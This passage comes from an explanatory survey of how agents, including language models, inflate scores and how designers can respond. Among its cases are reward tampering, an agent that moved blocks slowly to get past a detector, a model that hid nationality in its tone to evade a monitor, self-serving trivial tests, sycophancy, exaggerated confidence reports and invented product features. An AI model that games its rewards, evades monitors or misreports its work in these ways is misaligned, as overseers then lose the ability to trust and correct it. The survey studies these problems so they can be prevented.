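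Other evidence suggests that the scores contain some information. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001), whereas *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43. The two studies used different data, and a few accounts with very high karma can greatly change the correlation. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that posts on topics suggested by the platform averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts, and scored higher for how natural they sounded.

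Those suggestions came from instruction files, which may explain the agents' behaviour better than votes do. By default, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Most agents were therefore probably not optimizing for karma.

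Some of the people behind the agents did want karma. Ning Li found 118 identical posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", all from accounts that posted at very irregular times. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in his main sample, nearly all on a single day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator controlled them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

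Wiz's security review, *Hacking Moltbook*, found that 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each, and that anyone could post while posing as an agent. Fortune (2026) quotes a Wiz researcher describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But someone with 88 agents is unlikely to write all their posts by hand, so these figures are better evidence of who controlled the agents than of who wrote each post.

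Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. Agents that follow a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person's prompts should make the intervals irregular. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent were regular enough to count as autonomous, 55 percent were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest fell in between.

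These percentages are uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts acted at irregular times but far too fast for a person, so scripts can be irregular too. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again. But Li writes in one place that irregular accounts returned first and in another that regular ones did.

### What would separate cause from coincidence

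Researchers could test whether votes affect Moltbook's agents by repeating Muchnik and colleagues' experiment there. They would upvote randomly chosen posts and see whether the agents that wrote them then posted more or changed topics.

OpenAI could retrain the April update without the thumbs-up signal and compare the two models. Arena could publish the scores of every private version and the votes each model received after its release. Comparing these would show how much of a winning score was luck. Researchers would need a separate measure of quality to tell whether voters' preferences had misled developers.

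The token boom is harder to study because nobody can repeat it. SOL, the currency of the blockchain that hosted the 11 projects, also fell by 54 percent from its peak, so some of the tokens' 93 percent fall probably had nothing to do with AI agents. A comparison with similar tokens launched in the same weeks without an AI agent would better show what the AI label added, much as the dotcom study did for company names.

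Even good answers to these questions would not show how common such problems are. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the flattery was obvious, but subtler cases may never be detected.

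## Building a score that allows for manipulation

A designer who can't stop agents from inflating a score can still choose how strongly to react to it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) work out the best reaction when some agents are better than others at inflating their scores.

### One score, read four ways

Each agent has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ, and the designer can observe neither. The designer sees a score *x* and estimates quality as β*x* plus a constant, so the estimate moves by β for each point of the score. Every agent wants a high estimate. Inflating the score by *d* points costs an agent *d*²/(2*m*γ), where *m* is larger when the stakes are higher or the score is easier to manipulate. One more point of inflation gains β and costs *d*/(*m*γ), so the agent stops at *d* = *m*βγ and shows a score of

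*x* = η + *m*βγ

The designer can use the constant to subtract the average amount of inflation. If every agent had the same γ, this would recover η exactly, much as Stein's investors correctly discount inflated earnings. When γ differs between agents, the designer can't recover η exactly, because a high score may come from high quality or from skill at gaming. If η and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is (1 − β)² + *m*²β⁴. The first term comes from reacting too little to real differences in quality, and the second from reacting to differences in gaming.

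With *m* = 1, the results are:

| How the designer treats the score | β | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps re-estimating β from the latest scores | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best β | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who studied the score before anything depended on it would choose a β of 1, because nobody would have a reason to game it yet. Once agents start gaming the score, that choice is no better than ignoring the score.

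The designer might then collect new data and estimate β again. If agents expect a given β, the best new estimate from their scores is 1/(1 + β²). After a β of 1, the new estimate is 0.5. Agents then game less, so the next estimate rises to 0.8, and repeated estimates eventually settle at 0.68. The video site reached the same kind of stable point by retraining on its own data.

### Why it helps to underuse the score

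At β = 0.68, the designer makes the best use of the available scores. Lowering β slightly does almost no harm, since small changes near an optimum matter little, but it reduces every agent's gaming and so makes the scores more informative. Lowering β to 0.59 reduces the error that would remain under the best use of the scores from 0.32 to 0.26. The designer now reacts more weakly than would be best for these scores, which adds 0.03, for a total error of 0.29.

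Once agents have produced their scores in the belief that β will be 0.59, the designer is tempted to use 0.74 instead, which would cut the error by another 0.03, to 0.26. Agents who expect this will game more, and β ends up back at 0.68.

Competition makes the commitment harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks, so a competitive market will tend towards the 0.68 outcome. A large search engine or marketplace has a better chance of keeping its response muted, because websites and sellers game its rules specifically.

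In this example, most of the improvement comes from no longer taking the score at face value, and commitment adds little. Commitment can help much more when gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated, as they may be if sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products.

When the stakes are very high, using the score with even the best commitment is only a little better than ignoring it. If *m* rises to 2, the error is 4 when the score is taken at face value and 0.46 with the best commitment. At *m* = 10, the errors are 100 and 0.77.

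The model also assigns no value to any inflation. If students learn something useful while preparing for a test, a college that gives the test less weight also weakens their reason to study. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who values the effort itself may want a higher β.

### Combining several features

Most scores combine several measures, some of which are harder to game than others. A borrower can quickly lower the share of available credit they use by spreading their spending over more cards, but can't quickly lengthen their credit history. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) asks how to weight such measures and finds that hiding them from the decision-maker can help.

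Suppose we add a second feature to the example with *m* = 1. It equals true quality plus a random error with a variance of 1, and nobody can game it. Ball's equations then give the following:

| What the decision-maker does | Weight on the feature agents can game | Weight on the other feature | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both features and responds | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Sees only a combined score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
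| Sees both but commits to fixed weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

A lender who could see the individual features would want to weight the first at about 0.65 and the second at about 0.18. But the lender sees only the combined score and can't tell how much each feature contributed. The weights are set so that the score is right on average, so the lender can do no better than accept it. Hiding the features therefore achieves about 70 percent of what full commitment would, without requiring the lender to keep a promise.

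Hiding the features from the lender requires the company that computes the score to keep its promise about the weights. It also doesn't help when a linear score has only one feature, because the lender can work out the feature from the score.

### Setting the pass mark above the true standard

Some decisions are all or nothing, such as whether a regulator approves a car. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests for such decisions when an agent can falsify the inputs at a cost. Carmakers did this when they programmed engines to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

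Suppose quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the regulator wants to approve every car at 0 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the carmaker, and falsifying the measured quality upwards costs 1 per unit. If the pass mark is 0, every car above −1 passes, and a third of the approved cars are below standard. If the pass mark is 1, the maker of a car at −0.1 would have to spend 1.1 on falsification, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't falsify and the car fails. The maker of a car at 0.4 has to spend only 0.6, so it falsifies and the car passes. With the higher pass mark, the regulator therefore approves only the cars it wants to approve, and all of them.

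This works only because makers of good cars falsify their results. A maker whose car is at 0.5 fails the test if it doesn't falsify, even though the car meets the true standard. In one example by Perez-Richet and Skreta, the cost of falsifying can exceed half of what agents would gain from a perfectly accurate test. A discussion-paper version of *Test Design under Falsification* also considers tests that give nobody a reason to falsify. These tests leave agents better off but are less useful to the regulator.

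*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) supports adjusting in the same direction. It shows, in a simple model of automated classification, that a threshold below the true one can only hurt the designer.

A higher pass mark is not enough when falsification is cheap. If each unit costs 0.4, raising a car's score from −0.1 to even the top mark of 2 costs 0.84, which leaves a net gain of 0.16. To remove the incentive to falsify, the regulator has to give that car a 16 percent chance of approval without falsification. At still lower costs, the regulator must also reject some good cars at random, and if falsification is free, the regulator learns nothing from the test.

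A way to detect falsification can restore some of the information. Suppose a company submits 100 products, 30 good and 70 bad, and approving a bad one hurts the buyer as much as approving a good one helps. A test gives 20 of the good products a high grade and 10 a middle grade, while 10 bad products get a middle grade and 60 a low one. If the buyer accepts high and middle grades, 40 products pass. Now suppose the buyer can tell how many products the company falsified, though not which ones. Any falsification would make most middle-grade products bad, so the buyer would reject them all. By making 30 bad products look good, the company could get 20 more high grades, but it would lose its 20 middle-grade approvals and still have only 40 in total. It therefore has no reason to cheat, even if cheating costs nothing.

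*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation, and finds that deterring manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can commit keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain about the worker.

### Hidden and random criteria

In the models above, randomness alone doesn't reduce gaming, though designers often hope that agents won't game what they can't predict. Suppose a designer with one score tosses a coin after agents have acted to set β to 0.39 or 0.79. Agents care about the average, which is still 0.59, so they game as much as before. But the designer now reacts too weakly half the time and too strongly the other half, so the error rises from 0.29 to 0.34. Ball finds more generally that random linear scores can't beat fixed ones.

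Randomness can help in other settings. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue for random decisions in yes-or-no classification, and Ederer, Holden and Meyer, who show that random rewards can discourage workers from neglecting some of their tasks.

In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) ask whether an agent who must pass two tests should know their order. An agent who knows the order can prepare for each test in turn. For example, a bank can buy liquid assets before a liquidity check and sell them before a check on its debts. When agents only fake their qualities, Qiu and Shan find that strict tests in a fixed, known order work best, even though a random order would make this strategy riskier. The tests must be strict to exclude unqualified agents whatever the order, and a known order lets more qualified agents pass because it is easier to prepare for. When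 agents improve their real qualities instead, the designer should set the tests at the true standard and give them together or, under some conditions, in random order.

Keeping a scoring formula secret offers less protection against gaming now that anyone can ask a language model how to raise their score. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the response that a standard theory predicts. The models did not have the exact formula, but in most settings their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical response did. The advice sometimes called for more effort than the higher score was worth, so secrecy still made gaming less efficient.

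Manipulation is even easier for an agent trained on the score, because training itself reveals what the score rewards. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to identify users who approved of harmful advice without being told who they were.

### Confidence reports from language models

When several language models work on a question, a coordinating program may ask each how confident it is and use only the most confident answers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether this leads models to exaggerate their confidence. Six agents competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. When the instructions described a reward only for being selected, the agents' stated confidence averaged 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than under a neutral request, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed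 the cutoff for selection.

A common remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives an agent its highest expected score when it reports its true belief. Under the rule Zhou and colleagues used, exaggerating by *d* lowers an agent's expected score by *d*². If the cutoff is 0.1 above the agent's true belief, exaggerating enough to reach it lowers the expected score by only 0.01, so even a small reward for being selected outweighs the loss. Adding this rule reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

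Zhou and colleagues therefore subtracted the value of being selected, so that each agent's payoff rewarded only accuracy. A more elaborate version also rewarded agents for answers that proved relevant and penalized them for displacing better ones. In this test, the agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report.

| Payoff | Average distance from the agent's original belief | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff | Queries on which the right agents were selected |
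|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and selection | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Value of selection deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Deduction, credit and charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

"Right" here means the agents that honest reports would have selected. The tool seems to have made exaggeration more common when the payoff encouraged it, with 75.3 percent crossing the cutoff, up from 51.6 percent. The two tests differed in other ways, but we would expect this increase if better calculation helps an agent exploit a badly designed payoff.

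The deduction has to be accurate. In a further test, a 5 percent error in the estimated value of selection reduced the match with honest selections to about 15 percent for the simple deduction and 46.5 percent for the elaborate one. The method also can't deduct benefits that the platform doesn't know about. Checking answers is expensive, so the platform can check a random tenth of them and multiply the payments by ten, which preserves the average incentive. But this made the variance of the payments 15 to 30 times as large, and the theory assumes that agents don't mind risk.

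A designer can raise the bar for approval to allow for exaggeration instead of trying to prevent it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed and is scored for accuracy under a similar rule. Suppose the designer wants to approve actions with at least a 60 percent chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. The right bar is then 0.9, because exaggerating from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the agent's expected score by exactly 0.3², or 0.09. An agent with a true estimate of 0.7 exaggerates and gets approval, while one at 0.55 would lose more than approval is worth, so the approvals are all correct even though many of the reports are false.

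An agent that exaggerates from 0.6 to 1, the highest possible report, loses 0.16. If approval is worth more than that to the agent, no approval threshold separates the good proposals from the bad ones.

### Assumptions a capable AI agent may break

These designs depend on knowing how much agents can game the score. In the example with one score, a designer might commit to a β of 0.59 because gaming ability had a standard deviation of 1 among past agents. If the true standard deviation is above about 2.6, the designer would do better to ignore the score. If it is 10, the error is about 12, compared with 1 for ignoring the score. Past agents may be a poor guide to a newly trained model, particularly one that has learned a method of influence nobody has seen before.

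The models of Frankel and Kartik and of Ball also assume that each further point of inflation takes an agent more effort than the last. A person who writes fake reviews gets tired or runs out of plausible names, but a program may be able to write the thousandth review as easily as the first. An agent that can keep inflating its score with almost no effort resembles the carmaker that can falsify its test results effortlessly, in which case the regulator learns nothing from them.

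Copies of one model may have nearly the same ability to game the score. If so, gaming inflates their scores by similar amounts, and the inflation largely cancels when the designer ranks them against each other. To compare them accurately with people, other models or a fixed standard for safe deployment, the designer still needs to know how large the inflation is.

Quality and gaming ability may not be independent either. With a correlation of 0.5, the error at a β of 0.59 falls to about 0.15, because high scores come mostly from agents that are good at both. With a correlation of −0.5, the error rises to 0.43. A more capable model may well be better at both the work and the gaming, which suggests a positive correlation. But a model that puts its ability into gaming instead of the work would lower the correlation. The designer can't measure the correlation from the scores alone.

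## Changing what an agent is rewarded for, and when

Reacting less strongly to a score reduces gaming, but the agent still has some reason to game it. A designer can try to remove that reason by not rewarding what the agent gained by influencing its audience. To do this, the designer must either work out what the audience would have thought without that influence, or ask for its opinion when the agent cannot affect the answer.

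### Scoring as if the audience's beliefs had not moved

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call something "delicate" if a designer can't easily write a reward for it and an agent could easily manipulate it, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit for the effects of its action, except those that pass through something delicate.

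In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designer computes the reward as if the person had stayed put, pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. It will still use the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

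The same method can be applied to opinions. Suppose a user's rating of a chatbot is the quality of its answer plus the user's goodwill towards it. A careful answer has a quality of 6 and doesn't affect goodwill. A flattering answer has a quality of 3 and raises goodwill by 5. Ordinary training compares ratings of 6 and 8, and so favours flattery. With a path-specific objective, the designer would:

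1. Mark goodwill as delicate.
2. Choose a baseline, such as a plain reply, and estimate the user's goodwill after it (here, 0).
3. Compute the rating each answer would get with that amount of goodwill.

The careful answer now scores 6 and the flattering one scores 3. If the user arrives in a good mood that adds 2 points, both scores rise by 2, so flattery still gains nothing.

The baseline can come from simulating a trusted default policy, from a rule about how people's views usually change, or from assuming that their views stay the same. The last method is easiest, but it gives a poor estimate for someone whose views would have changed anyway.

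The designer also needs a causal model to know which effects to exclude. Suppose the flattering answer also sounds confident, which leads the user to overestimate its quality by 4. If the designer's model omits this effect, the flattering answer scores 7 and again gets the higher score. Experiments can't fully replace the model, because nobody can observe a user who has read the flattering answer but has the goodwill of someone who read the plain one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that when decisions extend over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the designer needs, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

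With a reflexive objective, the audience's beliefs determine the whole score, so a reward that excluded every effect on those beliefs would not reward good work either. The designer has to separate the user's judgment of the answer from the mood and standards behind that judgment, which is easy in an invented example but may be impossible with a real person.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on simulated recommender systems. Users became more interested in whatever topics a system showed them, and those who clicked became more loyal. Marking preferences as delicate slowed their drift, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But some drift occurred even when the system chose topics at random. The method removes an agent's incentive to change people, but the agent can still change them as a side effect.

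### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. The method doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs.

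For example, suppose an honest answer deserves a rating of 6 and a compliment deserves 2, but a compliment also puts the supervisor in a good mood, which adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is rated. If the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, the compliment gets 12 and the honest answer gets 6. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the agent gives compliments half the time. The good mood adds an average of 5 to each action's rating, so the honest answer averages 11 and the compliment 7. The difference is 4, as it would be if compliments had no effect on mood.

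This fails if an action raises only its own rating. Suppose a compliment makes the supervisor think better of compliments but not of honest answers. If the agent gives compliments a fraction *p* of the time, their average rating is 2 + 10*p*, which exceeds the honest answers' 6 when *p* is above 0.4. The agent then learns to give more compliments if it starts above that fraction, and to stop if it starts below it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing", and suspect that their method could still work if the agent rarely tries them.

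In one experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, and the agent could move the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

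With a different learning algorithm, the two approval methods had tampering rates of 26 and 12 percent. Using approval at all accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary training. An agent trained only to win approval for its next action has no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper, so these agents tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

Uesato and colleagues also tried using a detector to penalise tampering. The detector had caught nearly every case in an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

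The drawback of decoupling is that the supervisor has to judge actions without seeing their results. In this experiment, a neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval, so the agent had no person to persuade. The results are good evidence about tampering with a record, but much weaker evidence about influencing someone's judgment.

### Approval before the outcome is known

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", also rewards one action at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and expected future rewards. MONA replaces the future rewards with an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be.

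One MONA experiment trained a model to write tests for a program and then write the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 1 point for being correct, and the program then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.6 and 2, so it favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the program's later reward out when it scores the tests, so both kinds get 1 point and even slight approval for thoroughness favours thorough tests. In the experiment, the ordinary model scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set of high-quality ones. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

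In another test, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to approve it. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

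The protection disappears if approval depends on results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried basing approval of the rewritten application on a separate, fixed model's decision about it. The model in training learned to influence the fixed model through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way if traders spotted the hidden signal and bet on the agent's success. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a third MONA experiment and extends it to learned approval. It also notes that MONA could become equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

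MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merits. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training based on those players' approval would probably have discouraged that move. In early 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggested better monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of the time.

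MONA also doesn't stop influence that needs only one step. A flattering reply can win approval immediately, so sycophancy remains. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this problem to the preferences people express, not to errors in modelling them, so a more accurate reward model would not remove it. The paper considers it fairly straightforward to penalise agreement with the user if developers can reliably detect it. Doing so without losing the other benefits of training on preferences is harder, partly because users are often right, and a chatbot that loses points for agreeing with them may learn to contradict them.

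### Waiting until the audience knows the truth

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let people see the consequences of an answer before rating it. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A simulated shopper talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. Another step simulated what the shopper would discover about the product, and the shopper then rated the chatbot. The chatbot could affect the shopper's choice but not the product's true features.

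How well this works depends on how often people discover a false claim before they rate the agent. Suppose a shopper gives 5 stars to a chatbot that falsely says a television has the right resolution, but 1 star if they find out before rating it. An honest chatbot gets 3 stars. If a fraction *q* of shoppers find out in time, lying gets an average of 5 − 4*q* stars, which is more than honesty gets when *q* is less than half.

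In an experiment with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
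| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

The outcome in this experiment was unusually easy to check because the product either met the shopper's requirement or did not. People who bought nothing got no further information, so their ratings could not show that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Having Bob rate the system in hindsight would not help either, because he came to approve of the conspiracy theories it had shown him.

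Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because it rewards outcomes, which an agent working over many steps may be able to manipulate. This objection seems right for an agent that writes its own tests, but hindsight is safer for a shopping chatbot, which can't change a television's resolution. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the agent can affect the evidence the audience will eventually see.

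Companies delay managers' rewards for similar reasons, by making them wait for their shares to vest. But CEOs tend to release good news in the months their shares vest, which suggests that a delay can simply lead them to influence the share price around the payment date instead.

Spreading out the payment dates should help. In the earlier example of Stein's model, a manager who sells 5 percent of their shares in a year borrows enough from future earnings to cost the company about 2.0. If the manager instead sells 1 percent in each of five years, and we apply the formula to each year separately, the annual cost is about 0.07, or 0.36 in total. The total falls by more than four fifths because the cost rises with the square of the amount borrowed. But the manager still has some incentive to borrow every year, and bears more risk from events outside their control, for which they may demand higher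 pay.

A clawback lets a company recover pay after discovering that the manager didn't deserve it. In the example based on Jensen's account of Enron, a manager gained by defending an inflated share price if they could sell more than 20 percent of their shares before the truth came out. Suppose the company can recover the excess profit on those shares, but succeeds only one time in three, which is roughly the share of frauds that Dyck and colleagues estimate come to light. The manager then gains only if they can sell more than 30 percent. To deter a manager who could sell half their shares, the company would have to recover the profit 60 percent of the time. A clawback that applies only to false accounts would also not cover legal forms of influence, such as cutting research to meet a forecast.

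### Penalties based on noisy complaints

A platform may never learn the truth about what it sells. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and the platform saw only buyers' complaints. Some misled buyers did not complain, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the product features the models added were false, despite instructions to be honest.

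If *D* is the share of buyers who complain and *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, the platform lowers the reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

The tolerance τ, about 7.5 percent, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The overall severity is set by *c*, and λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. A seller loses nothing if 5 percent of buyers complain. If 17.5 percent complain, a seller with the worst reputation loses 0.1*c*, while one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*. Buyers tend to question a trusted seller less, so each lie produces fewer complaints, and the harsher penalty is meant to offset this.

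With this penalty, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91 percent under a strong penalty that had no tolerance. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers, so the penalty could protect buyers even if a seller kept lying.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They lied less only when Yang and colleagues followed a drop in a seller's score with a note to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. When the sellers could also remember this lesson, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A general reminder to reflect, given at the same times, had almost no effect.

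A platform usually can't write a seller's instructions, but an owner who is losing sales has a reason to add such a note. A model trained to maximise sales might also learn from the penalty without one.

A careful liar can also stay just below the tolerance. Yang and colleagues calculate that the best such strategy would mislead about 2 percent of buyers, rising to 12.5 percent if mistaken complaints became four times as common. When they told models to use this strategy, the models lied too much and lost their reputations.

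The method fails when complaints provide almost no information about lying. That could easily happen with credence goods, since a patient who never discovers that a treatment was unnecessary won't complain about it. A seller might also influence complaints by persuading unhappy buyers to keep quiet, or by posting complaints about its rivals, as some hotels apparently did.

Random audits don't rely on complaints, but they need large fines. If a lie earns 5 dollars and the platform can test one sale in 20, the fine has to exceed 100 dollars. The fine won't deter a seller who can disappear before paying it.

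### Names that an agent can't easily discard

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller that can cheat its customers and start again under a new name. A good reputation brings the seller more business, so it has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more.

Suppose customers entrust an agent with 100 dollars a week. Each week it can earn 5 dollars by serving them honestly, or it can take 60 dollars and disappear. If each week's delay reduces the value of a payment by 5 percent, staying honest forever is worth 100 dollars. Cheating is worth 60 dollars plus the value of whatever business the agent can rebuild. If the agent earns nothing while rebuilding and then recovers its old income, cheating is worth more than staying honest when rebuilding takes 17 weeks or less.

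The platform could require a 20-dollar deposit, which the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose tying up this money costs the agent 0.20 dollars a week. Cheating now pays only if rebuilding takes 10 weeks or less, but honest agents earn 4 percent less. Gatta and colleagues find the same trade-off in their model.

They also find that, under some conditions, an agent's temptation to cheat grows with its reputation, because the amount it can steal rises faster than the value of staying honest. A platform that relaxes its checks on highly rated agents could therefore be doing so when they have the most to gain from cheating.

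Erasing a cheat's whole record usually deters cheating more than letting the cheat keep part of it. But honest newcomers then also have to start with a poor reputation. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites Friedman and Resnick's result that, when new names are free, no arrangement can do better than making newcomers earn trust.

Hu and colleagues argue that a permanent name would not solve the problem for language-model agents. An owner can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory behind a name, so an agent's good record may come from a system that no longer exists. They add that such agents don't experience a bad reputation as a penalty, and can be copied or discarded almost for free. They therefore propose limiting and monitoring what agents can do in advance, instead of punishing them afterwards.

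The point about replaceable parts is strong. A platform could require owners to declare major changes and give less weight to older ratings, although an owner might hide a change. The argument about punishment is less convincing. A company doesn't feel pain either, but its owners change its conduct when it loses money. Tying an agent's name to an owner who can be sued or fined would give that owner a reason to correct the agent, though it would also exclude people who need to trade anonymously.

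Limits set in advance can reduce what an agent can gain by cheating. For example, a platform could hold a customer's payment until an evaluator has approved the work. The agent then can't take the money before approval, but it has a new reason to influence the evaluator.

### Explaining and advertising good work

An agent's work is often useful only if the agent influences its audience. A shopper can't choose the best television without knowing it exists, and a supervisor may reject a sound plan that nobody has explained. A rule that blocked all influence would also stop an agent from telling the shopper about the television or explaining the plan to the supervisor.

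Yang and colleagues require only that the features a seller advertises be real. This rule is relatively easy to enforce, but it lets a seller list ten true features and leave out the one that would have put the buyer off. Liang and colleagues measure whether the shopper ends up with something that meets their needs at a good price. A true but misleading description then counts against the chatbot if it leads to a bad purchase, and a helpful one counts in its favour. This makes accurate advice part of the underlying value as well as a way to raise the score. Liang and colleagues' test is better when someone can measure the result, but it needs far more information about each buyer.

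Farquhar, Varma and colleagues would let an agent explain its action before the overseer judges it. They accept that this makes it easier for the agent to win approval for a bad action in a single step. Inaccurate claims worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, so the risk is real. An overseer could reduce it by giving credit only for claims that someone has checked, though this would take more work and slow decisions down.

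Another possibility is to distinguish the beliefs an agent may change from those it may not. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt let the system earn users' loyalty through good recommendations, but gave it no credit for changing their tastes. The same rule would give an exercise app no credit for helping Bob to enjoy his physiotherapy, even if he had asked it to. The researchers describe the choice of what to protect as a complicated ethical decision. A company that profits from changes in its users' tastes has an interest in that decision, which is a good reason to give the users some say in it.
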